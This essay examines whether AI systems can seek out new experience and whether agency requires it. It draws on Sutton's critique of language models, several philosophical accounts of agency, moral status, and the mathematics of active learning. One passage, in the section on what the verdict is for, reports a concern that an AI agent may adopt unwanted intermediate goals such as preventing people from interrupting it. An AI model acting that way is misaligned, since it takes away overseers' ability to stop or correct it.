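# Can AI Systems Seek Out New Experience, and Does Agency Depend on It?

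## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time, using patterns it has drawn from a very large collection of writing. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Engineers decide what goes into the collection. People seek out much of their knowledge themselves. They open drawers, ask questions, drop things to see whether they break, and move to another town. Some researchers see this as a deep difference between people and machines, and some conclude from it that AI systems lack agency, the capacity to act for goals of one's own.

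The idea is older than today's chatbots. In *The agent perspective* (2020), a set of articles from the Cambridge mathematics magazine Plus, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind current models, attributed the gap between people and machines to agency. He argued that machines would need the ability babies have from birth to interact with the world, watch what happens and adapt. According to Physics World, David Silver, another prominent machine-learning researcher, told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that current AI is like a student cramming for an exam, while the AI he wants is like a baby exploring its world.

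As an argument in premises, the claim runs:

1. A trained model learns only from data that others selected.
2. People can seek out new experience.
3. Agency requires being able to seek out new experience.
4. Therefore the model lacks agency.

Experience here means what a system observes as a result of its own actions; the word implies nothing about feeling.

The conclusion does not logically depend on premise 2. That premise serves to make premise 3 plausible, since people are the clearest case of agents and they do go looking for things, and to establish that the model is being compared with people. Premise 1 is only about where a model's learning came from, so it leaves open what the model can do, which is the subject of premise 3. A person taught entirely from set texts can still seek out new experience afterwards. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a model trained this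 way cannot do so, and whether that is true depends on how people build and use these systems.

### One model, from training to use

A language model begins as a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the network a stretch of mostly human-made text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the token that did come next. Researchers often call this penalty the surprise. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 when *p* = 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* = 0.01. The program adjusts the weights slightly so that the same text would produce less surprise next time, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

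During pretraining, the network's predictions don't affect the text. Whether a prediction is right or wrong, the next token is the one the document's writer put there. The network is therefore a passive learner, meaning that it has no influence on which data it receives. An active learner chooses questions or actions partly for what they will teach it.

Next the company trains the model on examples of good answers and then, usually, by reinforcement learning, which Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The system tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human raters who read an answer and judge it, or from a check on what the answer does, such as running a piece of code. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical theorems.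 It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. People chose the checker and decided what would count as success, but nobody selected the generated proofs individually, which makes premise 1 harder to state than it looks.

After the company releases the model, the weights usually stay fixed. When a user types a question, the model's context is that question plus any other input it has while producing an answer. If the user mentions a nut allergy in the first message, the model can take account of it in the tenth, because the first message is still in the context. The conversation doesn't change the weights, and Silver and Sutton observed in 2025 that little or no information typically carries over from one conversation to the next. Some products now save notes about a user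 and insert them into later contexts, which carries information forward without changing the weights.

The company can also connect the same model to tools and run it in a loop, so that it acts, gets the result and acts again. The resulting system is an AI agent, and the software that supplies its tools, memory and loop is the harness. *AIs and Humans with Agency* (Mumford, 2026) describes such a design from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, with search queries, external tools and a memory attached to the language model. If someone asks such an agent when a museum opens, the model writes a search query, the harness runs it and adds the results to the context, and the model produces an answer or another query. The agent uses the same weights as the chatbot. A statement about what "the model" can or cannot seek out may therefore refer to the weights alone, the chatbot or the agent, and it may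 be true of one and false of another.

### Sutton's case against language models

The most forceful recent version of the claim comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In *Richard Sutton*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode from 26 September 2025, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked him what the language-model view of AI leaves out. Sutton answered in terms of intelligence and goals, so the reader has to add the step to agency. But he supplied premise 1 and something close to premise 3.

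Experience, on his account, is what happens in the course of a life: you do things, see what follows, and learn from that. Language models learn from something else, which he summed up as "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". He added that material of this kind, which tells the learner what to do, is never available in ordinary life. Patel asked about school. Sutton withdrew the "never" but held that school is an exception on which nobody should base a theory of learning. (They disagreed about infants as well, and about how much of what infants do is imitation.)

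His second complaint was that language models have no goal. Patel proposed predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this does not count, because predicting the tokens does not influence them. That is accurate for pretraining. Patel then argued that models that solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad surely aim at correct solutions. Sutton partly agreed. He said that mathematics is closer to planning, and that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof, a goal that they "are in some way given". But he denied that this carries over to the empirical world, where a learner has to find out the consequences of its actions. If a system can have a goal because somebody supplied it, then showing that it has a goal leaves open whether a supplied goal is enough for agency.

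Sutton and Patel also disagreed about surprise. If asked what the user will probably type next, a chatbot will produce a guess. Sutton did not accept this as a prediction "in the substantive sense", because nothing in the model changes if the user types something else. Patel answered that a model working through a mathematics problem will often drop one approach midway and start on another. Sutton was talking about changes to the model's weights, while Patel was describing a change in the context. Surprise is the quantity that drives changes to the weights in pretraining, but the weights do not change in ordinary use.

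In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton again complained that a language model does not learn while it is running: "the weights never change". When the interviewer mentioned that assistants store memories about their users and adapt within a conversation, he gave the same answer. He considers this a serious defect because of the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains other minds. No amount of preparation could cover it all, so a system has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it encounters, such as the habits of a particular client.

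His former student Khurram Javed was more exact in the same interview. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining but objects that the learning stops afterwards. He also named two exceptions, both models from the coding company Cursor. As he understands it, Cursor gathers data from many users of its Tab model and then updates the weights in one batch, and he believed that it was updating its Composer model too. He explained that Cursor uses large batches because adjusting a whole network to a single new example tends to damage what it had learned before. "Never" is thus a fair description of common practice in 2026 but too strong as a universal statement. It is also stricter than the standard Sutton had accepted a year earlier, when he and Silver wrote in a footnote that a reinforcement learner may adapt "by any means", such as changing its weights or adapting within its context.

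Sutton and Javed have a commercial stake in this claim. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reported the launch of their company, Oak Lab, in July. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet against today's AI models* describes the lab's purpose as building agents that learn continuously from their environment.

Sutton's criticism is narrower than the headlines suggest. In remarks that The Indian Express dates to June 2026, he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. Ordinary generative AI, he argued, produces variations but can't tell which are good. Yet The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* also reports that he considers some systems capable of true discovery, including AlphaProof and Claude Code. Claude Code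 is a coding agent built on a language model, and it can run the code it has written and find out whether the tests pass. So Sutton's criticism applies to a language model that only answers, but may not apply to one that can check its answers against something outside itself.

### Four questions in place of one

"Cannot seek new experience" runs several things together. For any given system it helps to ask separately:

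- Does the system influence what it observes?
- Does it act in order to learn?
- Does it keep what it learns?
- Did it set the aim?

Even a thermostat has influence over what it observes, since switching on the heating changes the temperature it will measure next. To act in order to learn, a system must also choose an action at least partly because of what the result will reveal. It keeps what it learns if the result still has an effect after the task or conversation is over, whether through the weights or through stored notes. The aim is the purpose the learning serves.

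Sutton's complaint about training data is about influence, his remarks on surprise and fixed weights are about keeping, and his remarks on goals are about the aim. He said the least about acting in order to learn, though he told Patel that an animal's reward should include a component for understanding its environment better.

A chatbot helping someone fix a printer has some influence over what it observes, because its replies affect what the user types next. If it asks which model of printer the user owns, the question has the form of an action taken in order to learn. But the chatbot might ask only because helpdesk transcripts in its training data have a question at that point, and the question would look the same either way. The user's answer stays in the context until the conversation ends, and is then lost unless the product saves notes. The goal of fixing the printer came from the user,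 and the company trained the chatbot to be helpful.

An agent that searches the web has far more influence over what information it receives. Asked to compare three heat pumps, it chooses the queries and the pages, and what it finds on one page can determine which it opens next. A search has little use except to bring in information, so the case for calling this acting in order to learn is stronger than with the printer question, although the learning serves the user's task. When the task is done, the agent may leave notes that it can open next time, or it may leave nothing. The user set the overall aim, but the agent may form smaller aims along the way, such as checking a manufacturer's efficiency figure against an independent test without being asked. An answer to the question about aims therefore has to specify which level it concerns.

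Young children are a common example in this debate. The writer for Plus recalls a baby son who liked to throw everything out of his high chair, and who learned that things fall and that his parents would fetch them. Bengio comments that two-year-olds know physics without equations or lessons because they "experiment and see what happens". The boy clearly influenced what he observed, and he kept what he learned. His parents had put him in the chair and handed him the spoon, but no one had told him to throw it. It is harder to tell whether he threw it to find something out or because he enjoyed the clatter and the attention.

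The boy was also not necessarily an agent in every sense of the word. Mumford, who argues that language models lack agency because they only provide what people request, describes children as full-fledged agents from about age five, when they can remember episodes from their own past, anticipate future events and understand that other people have minds. By that standard, children seek out experience for years before they have full agency, so seeking it out cannot be sufficient for agency, though it may be necessary.

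## Choosing a standard of agency

Premise 3 of the argument was that agency requires the ability to seek out new experience. Whether that is true depends on what agency is, and philosophers disagree widely on this. Mumford's standard excludes toddlers, while a well-known biological account includes bacteria.

Seeking experience here means acting in order to learn, not just having some influence over what one observes. If, on a given account of agency, something can be an agent without being able to seek experience, then the ability is not necessary and premise 3 fails. If something can have the ability without being an agent, then the ability is not sufficient, and showing that a machine explores won't prove that it is an agent.

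### Acting on beliefs and desires

Most philosophers start from intentional action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who wrote in the 1950s and 1960s. It equates agency with the capacity to act intentionally, and acting intentionally with something close to acting for a reason. Davidson's work also led to the theory that an action is intentional if the agent's desires and beliefs cause it in the right way. For example, a woman's hunger and her belief that the fridge is in the kitchen cause her to switch on the kitchen light. The phrase "in the right way" excludes accidents. A waiter who wants to drop a tray to spite his manager may become so nervous at the thought that his hands shake and the tray falls. His desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the tray intentionally.

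Davidson holds that one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar without meaning to. Similarly, the baby who threw things from his high chair may have thrown the spoon intentionally without intending to find out anything about spoons. Only an intention to find something out would make the throw a case of seeking experience.

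An agent in this sense need not want to know anything or be able to seek experience. The hungry woman already has the belief she needs, and she would act just as intentionally if other people had supplied all her beliefs. But anything that seeks experience in the full sense is already an agent, because doing something in order to find something out means acting on a desire to know and a belief about how to learn it. This helps little with machines, because one would have to show that a system has beliefs and desires before calling its web search an act of seeking.

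Philosophers disagree about what would show that a system has mental states. Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe them to a system when doing so lets us predict its behaviour. Most defenders of the causal theory also require the system to have internal states that actually represent the world. Davidson thought in 1982 that only humans have such states, because having them requires competence in language. At the time, this requirement ruled out every nonhuman animal and, in practice, every machine. It does not obviously rule out a language model, although producing fluent text may fall short of the competence he had in mind.

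A recent version of this view comes much closer to premise 3. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, restate Davidson's account in a mathematical framework where an agent chooses actions partly to reduce its uncertainty, whenever that should help it later. In that framework, being a rational agent includes being able to explore, so premise 3 is roughly true, but only by definition.

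Other philosophers require more for agency. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette and wants not to want it. Michael Bratman looked instead to the policies by which people govern themselves over time. Curiosity meets neither standard, since a cat can be curious but presumably has no view on whether it should be. Alfred Mele defended the simpler theory by pointing out that it was meant to explain intentional action in general, rather than the most refined human kinds in particular. Anyone who denies that AI systems have agency because they cannot stand back from their desires and revise them would have to deny it to cats for the same reason.

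### Agency as self-maintenance

A standard of agency that requires beliefs and desires seems too demanding for simple organisms. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) instead defines an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. An agent must meet three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

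A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the chemical network it consists of and the membrane that separates it from the water, which gives it individuality. It has to keep producing itself or die, so some chemicals are good for it and others are poison, which gives it norms that nobody assigned to it. It also steers towards the sugar, whereas a speck of dirt would drift. This makes the interaction asymmetrical, because its source is more in the bacterium than in its surroundings.

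Swimming changes what the bacterium senses next. But the bacterium would still satisfy the definition if it never moved to gain information, as long as its movements helped keep it alive. Seeking experience is therefore not necessary for agency on this account, and it isn't sufficient either. A robot that maps a building by always entering the room it has the least information about is seeking experience, but it is not an agent if engineers built it, engineers repair it and nothing is at stake for it.

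Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied the three conditions to ChatGPT and concluded that it is not an autonomous agent. It fails on individuality because people, rather than its own activity, build and maintain it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say whether the individual would be the network, the numbers passing through it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program is running. It fails on normativity because its training penalty came from outside and nothing it does puts its own continuation at risk. It fails only partly on asymmetry. A prompt sets the model going, but each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so it shapes some of what it then responds to. Tools and memory increase that share.

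Barandiaran and Almendros give one weak piece of evidence, the claim that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. Patel's example of a model that changes course midway through a mathematics problem counts against this claim, and Barandiaran and Almendros themselves accept that training on reasoning gives models procedures with some of the structure of purposeful work. Their main argument still holds, because a model that caught all its own errors would still be applying a standard that its trainers had chosen, and would still lose nothing by failing.

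Including self-maintenance in the definition at all is harder to defend. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models readily count as agents in a different tradition, which holds that having a mind is a matter of drawing inferences from representations of the world. Their verdict therefore rests on a prior theory of life and mind. It also doesn't permanently exclude machines, since Barandiaran and colleagues say their definition is not restricted to living things. The later paper extends the idea of self-maintenance from metabolism to habits. On this view, a person is partly a network of habits that her actions sustain. An AI agent whose notes guide its work, and whose work then rewrites its notes, at least faintly resembles this.

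### A threshold and a set of scales

A third group of philosophers wants a definition that requires neither mental states nor a metabolism. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) take people and the higher animals as their model cases and ask how such creatures relate to their surroundings. On their account, an agent's actions always depend on three factors, and change them in turn: its accessible history (what that individual has learned and done), its adaptive repertoire (the range of things it can do, which it can extend), and its environment. An agent can also form new goals while pursuing the ones that evolution or a designer gave it. For example, a capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to get at food by cracking things open with a stone, and may then start cracking open any object it finds.

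Bacteria, the model agent for Barandiaran and colleagues, do not count as agents for van Lier and Muñoz-Gil. How a single-celled organism responds to light seems to depend entirely on its kind and not on what that individual has experienced.

Agents of this sort must have experience and keep it, but they don't have to seek it. The monkey picked up its skill by watching others, and an animal's history could build up entirely as a by-product of finding food. Seeking experience isn't sufficient either. Coscientist, a research system built on GPT-4, could search the web, read technical documentation, run code and control laboratory equipment. Given the name of a chemical reaction, it looked up suitable conditions, calculated the quantities, read how to operate a heater-shaker, and ran the reaction. Although it plainly sought information, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call it more of a tool than an agent,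 because its four tools were fixed and its planner started from scratch after each experiment.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are more generous to Smallville, a simulated town where language models controlled the inhabitants. Each character kept a lasting record of events, periodically summarized what it had been doing, and planned its day. The researchers who built the town prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom passed the invitation on, and those who accepted changed their plans. Although the researchers disclaimed genuine agency for the characters, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could call them genuine agents inside the simulation. They also think a system would deserve consideration as an agent if it combined this kind of memory with Coscientist's ability to act in the real world and could make new tools for itself. They expected that such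 a system might exist by the time their paper appeared.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, do without a threshold. They describe seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the actions open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals and directing resources towards them.
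3. Expectation: assigning an expected value to each available action.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting an action on that basis or another.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

Each system has a profile across the seven dimensions. A motion-sensitive light switch gives one of a fixed set of responses and scores very low overall. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva or the vacuum cleaner some claim to agency, but they would not say the same of a grain of sand in a current.

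Seeking experience is not one of the seven. A system would do it by combining several of them. It would have to expect an action to be informative, choose the action partly for that reason, and learn from the result. Still, Chai and Railton come closer than most to supporting premise 3. They point out that agents act on expectations that may prove wrong, so every time an agent acts, it is also running a kind of experiment. They write that "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry". Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and played better as its developers removed human input.

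This establishes that acting is a way of learning, which is weaker than premise 3. A man who walks to the post office to send a parcel may discover that it has closed down. He learned something by going, but he didn't go in order to learn. And if agency comes in degrees along several scales, a system that never seeks anything out can still have some of it. At most, it follows that seeking information gives a system a fuller profile of agency, which is plausible but doesn't show that a system that never does so lacks agency.

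### Two ways of rejecting the question

So far each account treats agency as something a system either has or has to some degree. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that there is no fact about whether a system has agency until an observer has made some choices. It starts from a version of Barandiaran's conditions, divided into four, and argues that each one requires a decision. The first is where the system ends and its environment begins. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick that a person is holding counts as part of the person for some activities. The observer must also decide which variables to use when tracing an action to its cause, what counts as a real goal, and how large a change in behaviour must be to count as adaptation.

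The question about goals is the most troublesome. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° perfectly fits the goal of setting the room to 20°. The problem has an exact form in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning which is used to infer a system's reward from its behaviour. Suppose the reward is *R*(*s*, *a*) = 0 for every situation *s* and every action *a*. Every way of behaving then earns the same total of zero, so anything a system does is optimal and consistent with this reward. An observer therefore cannot identify a system's goal from its behaviour alone and has to add some principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

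Whether the chatbot adapts depends on what counts as adaptation. A fixed rule that assigns an action to each input can give different actions for different inputs, so it is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Sutton and Patel's disagreement about surprise also depended on definitions, and each was right under his own.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, and this goes further than their examples do. They leave open how one should choose, but they mention Dennett's suggestion that we treat a system as an agent when it is useful to do so, and once someone has a purpose, some frames are more useful than others. An earlier paper, *Agents and Devices* (2018), even offers a way to calculate this. Any physical system can be described as an agent pursuing a goal or as a device responding mechanically to its inputs. The method finds,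 roughly, the goal that best fits the observed behaviour, allowing for occasional random actions, and also the mechanical rule that best fits it, allowing for occasional departures. It then compares how probable each description makes the behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) + P(behaviour | device) × P(device)]

If the two descriptions start out equally probable and the behaviour is nine times as likely under the agent description, the probability of the agent description becomes 0.9. The observer still chooses the starting probabilities and the list of possible goals, which matters particularly for exploration. Adding "learn the layout" to a list that contains only destinations may make a robot that visits every room once look quite purposeful instead of aimless.

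A more radical objection comes from sociology and anthropology. In *Agents without Agency*, presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give one another when they hold one another to account, and that it is a mistake to look for it inside a model. They cite a study in which some people who talked with a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not. They think it makes no sense to say a model has "more" agency than its predecessor, and that one can only ask who treats it as an agent, when, and to whose advantage.

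If they are right, premise 3 is neither true nor false of any model, though people may start to treat a system as an agent partly because it regularly looks things up. But people can be wrong about what is an agent. Courts in medieval Europe sometimes tried pigs for killing children. If being an agent just means being treated as one, it is hard to say what mistake those courts made about the pigs. We can also check a program's logs to see whether it chooses its own search queries, and the answer doesn't depend on what people think of the program.

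### A thermostat, a chatbot and a coding agent

Comparing three systems shows how much the choice of account matters. The thermostat switches the heating on below 20° and off above it. The chatbot is a released language model with fixed weights, no tools and no saved notes. The coding agent uses the same weights, but its harness lets it read files, run programs and keep a file of notes that it will open next time. Someone asks the coding agent to find out why a calendar program shows the wrong date. It adds a line that prints an intermediate value and runs the program. The only reason to print the value is to see it, since printing does nothing to fix the fault, so this is about as clear an example of acting in order to learn as software provides.

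Computer scientists have their own standard of agency. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an agent as a persistent system that pursues goals, decides when to act, and works in an environment nobody has fully described to it in advance. For Foster, an agent differs from older automatic software because it works out its course of action as it goes instead of carrying out a policy that a programmer wrote beforehand.

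| Account | Thermostat | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires, as real internal states | No, on most readings | Disputed | Disputed, though there is more purposeful behaviour to explain |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | No, but it does more of the steering |
| History, repertoire and new goals | No | No | Possibly, if notes last, tools can grow and new goals form |
| Seven graded capacities | Very low on nearly all | Represents much, initiates little | High on planning and monitoring; people usually set the end goal |
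| Engineering sense | No, it follows a fixed rule | No, it keeps no state | Yes |

The chatbot and the coding agent have identical weights, so an account that distinguishes their agency has to attribute it to the whole system of model, tools, memory and loop. The engineering standard and the seven capacities both do this. Chai and Railton say that early chatbots only react to prompts, while agents built on GPT-4 can seek out what a task requires, for example by checking showtimes and reviews before buying a cinema ticket. The self-maintenance standard groups the cases differently, separating the bacterium from all three machines, however resourceful the coding agent may be.

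A verdict on agency can also change without any change in how much the system seeks. If we delete the coding agent's notes after every task, it will print intermediate values and explore as much as before, but it will no longer have an accessible history, so it can't meet van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's standard. Such a history is no longer unusual, since Chai and Railton report that most modern AI agents have components for memory, tool use and continual adaptation. But those components may not let an agent build up a history that shapes its goals, and having a notes file doesn't prove that they do.

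This comparison gives little support to Premise 3. Only the active-inference version of Davidson's account comes close to requiring that an agent be able to seek experience. The other accounts make agency depend on whether the system keeps what it learns, where its goals came from, or what happens inside it. Someone who wants to show that a particular AI system lacks agency would usually do better to argue from one of these other accounts and name it.

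### What the verdict is for

The accounts have different jobs, and which of them to use depends on why one is asking.

Someone who gives a coding agent access to a company's files mainly wants to know what it will do. Dennett's test, the calculation in *Agents and Devices* and Foster's engineering standard all suit that purpose because they concern how a system behaves. Whether the agent maintains itself or feels anything is irrelevant here. Information seeking matters, though, because an agent that seeks information may open files and pages that nobody mentioned to it. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, whose passenger names the destination and leaves every other decision to the car. Leaving decisions to such systems is what makes them useful, but it also creates the risk Chai and Railton describe, that a system will adopt intermediate goals its users never wanted, such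 as preventing people from interrupting it.

According to *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), calling a system an agent does not shift any moral responsibility from people onto the system. Timaite and Castelle criticise that paper for treating agency as a property that can increase, but they have the same worry about blame. They suspect that talk of "agentic" models will suit companies that want to blame the model when something goes wrong. One can accept this warning without accepting their whole theory.

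Chai and Railton would go further and hold the systems themselves to account. The law already deals with artificial agents such as corporations. A court can fine a corporation or break it up without supposing that it has a single mind or any moral feelings. They think the law could treat AI agents similarly. The comparison helps up to a point, because punishing a company does not excuse the managers who broke the law. But a corporation has property that a court can take and directors who want to avoid a fine. An AI agent typically has neither, so for now a penalty would have to reach the people or firms behind it to have any effect. This is still true when a system finds its own information. If anything, a firm has more reason to supervise a system that can look things up and act on what it finds.

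The remaining purpose is to decide moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake, so that it can be wronged. The usual basis is the capacity to feel, but some philosophers hold that agency could also be a basis, even in a being that felt nothing. Their moral premise is that a being with sufficiently robust agency has interests that count. Their factual premise is that some AI systems have such agency, or may soon, because of how they plan, reason and choose between actions. The definition of "robust" has to exclude thermostats and probably vacuum cleaners. Robust agency might involve endorsing one's own aims and holding to them, which Frankfurt's and Bratman's accounts emphasize.

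Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil remark that if an artificial system's actions were authentic in the way ours are, treating it purely as an instrument might no longer be appropriate. Since they deliberately leave consciousness out of their definition, their remark makes sense only if agency can matter morally to some degree without feeling, a claim they don't argue for.

One objection is that nothing matters to a system that feels nothing. A chess program that loses has failed to reach its goal, but nobody has wronged it. Corporations are a stronger example. They plan, pursue goals over decades and can suffer losses, yet few people think a company has moral claims beyond those of its staff, owners and customers.

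Defenders of the agency argument can reply that feeling is not all that matters morally, even among people. If a man breaks a promise to his dying mother and she never learns of it, many would say he has wronged her, although she feels no worse. The objector will answer that the example may be persuasive because she was able to feel. Defenders can also reply that overriding a self-governing being's decisions can be wrong even when it causes that being no distress. Corporations act through the decisions of people who already have moral status, so it is unclear what we can learn from them about a system that does its own planning. These replies do not prove the moral premise, but together they make it hard to dismiss without further argument, at least for a system far more self-governing than a coding agent working through a list of faults.

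Agency could also matter indirectly, as evidence of feeling. In the animals we know best, learning from results and balancing goals go together with signs of pain and pleasure. A researcher looking for consciousness in an unfamiliar creature therefore has some reason to look for agency first. The inference is weaker for a language model, because it can acquire the same outward behaviour from training on human writing. Barandiaran and Almendros have this connection between agency and mind in view when they insist on using the word "agency" strictly. They argue that minds developed out of agency in nature, so calling a language model an agent suggests that it is already on the way to having a mind. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that existing AI agents have conscious sensations, and add that very little is understood about what produces such sensations.

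Seeking experience has no special role in determining moral status. An animal that could feel pain but never explored anything would have a moral claim on us because of the pain. When the coding agent prints a value to see what it is, that counts towards moral status only if it is part of a much richer kind of agency or a sign that the system can feel.

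## What a learner gains by choosing its own data

Seeking experience can greatly speed up learning and settle questions that observation alone never would, though it may not be what makes something an agent. In simple cases, one can calculate how much it helps.

### Ten answers or two thousand

Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off hidden somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, narrowing its location down to an interval 0.001 wide. Points below the cut-off are labelled "no" and all others are labelled "yes". For example, the line could represent doses of a drug, with the cut-off at the lowest dose that works.

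A learner that picks its own points asks first about 0.5. If the label there is "yes", the cut-off can't be above 0.5, so the learner asks about 0.25 next. Each answer halves the range where the cut-off could be, so ten answers reduce it to 1/1,024 of the line, which is narrow enough.

A passive learner receives labelled points that fall at random. Only two of them matter, the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", because the cut-off lies between them. With *n* points, each of these two is about 1/(*n* + 1) from the cut-off on average, so the gap between them is about 2/(*n* + 1) wide. Narrowing this gap to 0.001 takes about 2,000 points. Most of them are useless when they arrive, since a learner that already knows the cut-off is between 0.6 and 0.7 gains nothing from a label at 0.2. The difference between the two learners grows with the precision required. To reach 0.0001, the learner that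 chooses its own points needs 14 answers and the passive learner needs about 20,000.

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) opens with a version of this example in which the learner receives a large pool of unlabelled points and chooses which ones to have labelled, rather than placing points wherever it likes. It needs roughly as many points as the passive learner but very few labels. This helps when unlabelled data is plentiful and labels are scarce, as when a hospital has a million scans but only three radiologists to label them.

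Choosing can also save very little. Suppose the label is "yes" inside a hidden interval 0.001 wide and "no" everywhere else. Divide the line into 1,000 slots of that width, one of which is the interval. Each "no" rules out only one slot. Checking the slots in order takes about 500 probes on average and nearly 1,000 at worst, and no other order is better. Random probing takes about 1,000 on average, so choosing saves only a factor of two. Dasgupta proved that any method needs on the order of 1/ε labels in such cases, where ε is the width of the interval. A wide interval is much easier to find. If it covers a quarter of the line, a few random probes will usually hit it, and halving then finds its two ends.

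Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warn against reading too much into such limits, because they showed that active learning helps in the long run in many situations where researchers had thought it didn't. For instance, the long search for the hidden interval happens only once, and after the first "yes" each further digit of precision takes a handful of answers. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) describes a method that also works when no rule fits all the labels perfectly. The number of labels it needs is never above the usual bound for passive learning, and for some problems it is exponentially lower.

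But data that a learner didn't choose need not be random. A teacher who knows that the cut-off is at 0.7 can supply the labelled points 0.6996 and 0.7004, so the learner needs two labels instead of ten. Many textbook examples are picked this way. A comparison with random points therefore exaggerates what a reader loses by not choosing its own data, but only on questions that people have already answered, because a teacher has to know the answer to pick such points.

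### How much an answer is worth

Statisticians measure the value of a question by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that it is likely to bring. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by Lindley. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here the *p*s are the probabilities that the learner gives to the possibilities. Two equally likely possibilities make 1 bit of uncertainty, and 1,024 make 10 bits. The expected information gain of an action is then

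EIG = *H* before the action − average *H* after seeing its result

The formula uses an average because the learner doesn't know the result in advance. As *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains, the learner has to use its current beliefs to predict how likely each result is. If those beliefs are badly mistaken, it can misjudge which experiment would teach it most.

The formula accounts for both searches above. When the cut-off could be anywhere on the line, a question about 0.5 is equally likely to get a "yes" or a "no" and gives the learner a full bit. A question about 0.9 will probably get a "yes" and gives only 0.47 bits. Picking out one slot in a thousand takes about ten bits, so it takes ten well-placed questions. In the search for the short interval, the first probe has one chance in a thousand of a "yes" and yields about 0.011 bits, wherever the learner puts it. If the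 learner could ask whether the interval was in the left half of the line, ten questions would again be enough. How much a learner can gain by choosing its own data therefore depends heavily on what actions it can take.

### Watching and intervening

In both searches, a passive learner with enough data gets there eventually. With cause and effect it may never get there.

Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are each on half the time and match 90% of the time. We know that one controls the other, but not which. Whether X controls Y or Y controls X, both lamps are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each is on alone 5% of the time. Anything an observer could see is as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so the observer gains 0 bits of information about which lamp is in control, however long they watch.

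An intervention means setting a variable oneself instead of watching it vary. Someone reaches in and switches X on. If X controls Y, then Y will be on with probability 0.9. If Y controls X, forcing X on has no effect on Y, which will be on with probability 0.5. Starting from even odds, the overall probability that Y is on is 0.7. If it is on, the probability that X controls Y rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.64. If it is off, that probability falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.17. The uncertainty left over is 0.940 bits in the first case and 0.650 in the second, so the expected gain is

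1 − (0.7 × 0.940 + 0.3 × 0.650) ≈ 0.147 bits

One trial is weak evidence, but many trials together can be strong evidence. If someone switches X on ten times and finds that Y is on in nine of those trials, the odds that X controls Y are about 40 to 1.

The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that a hidden switch controls both lamps. Forcing X on would have no effect on Y in that case either, so the experimenter would also have to set Y to distinguish the hidden switch from control by Y.

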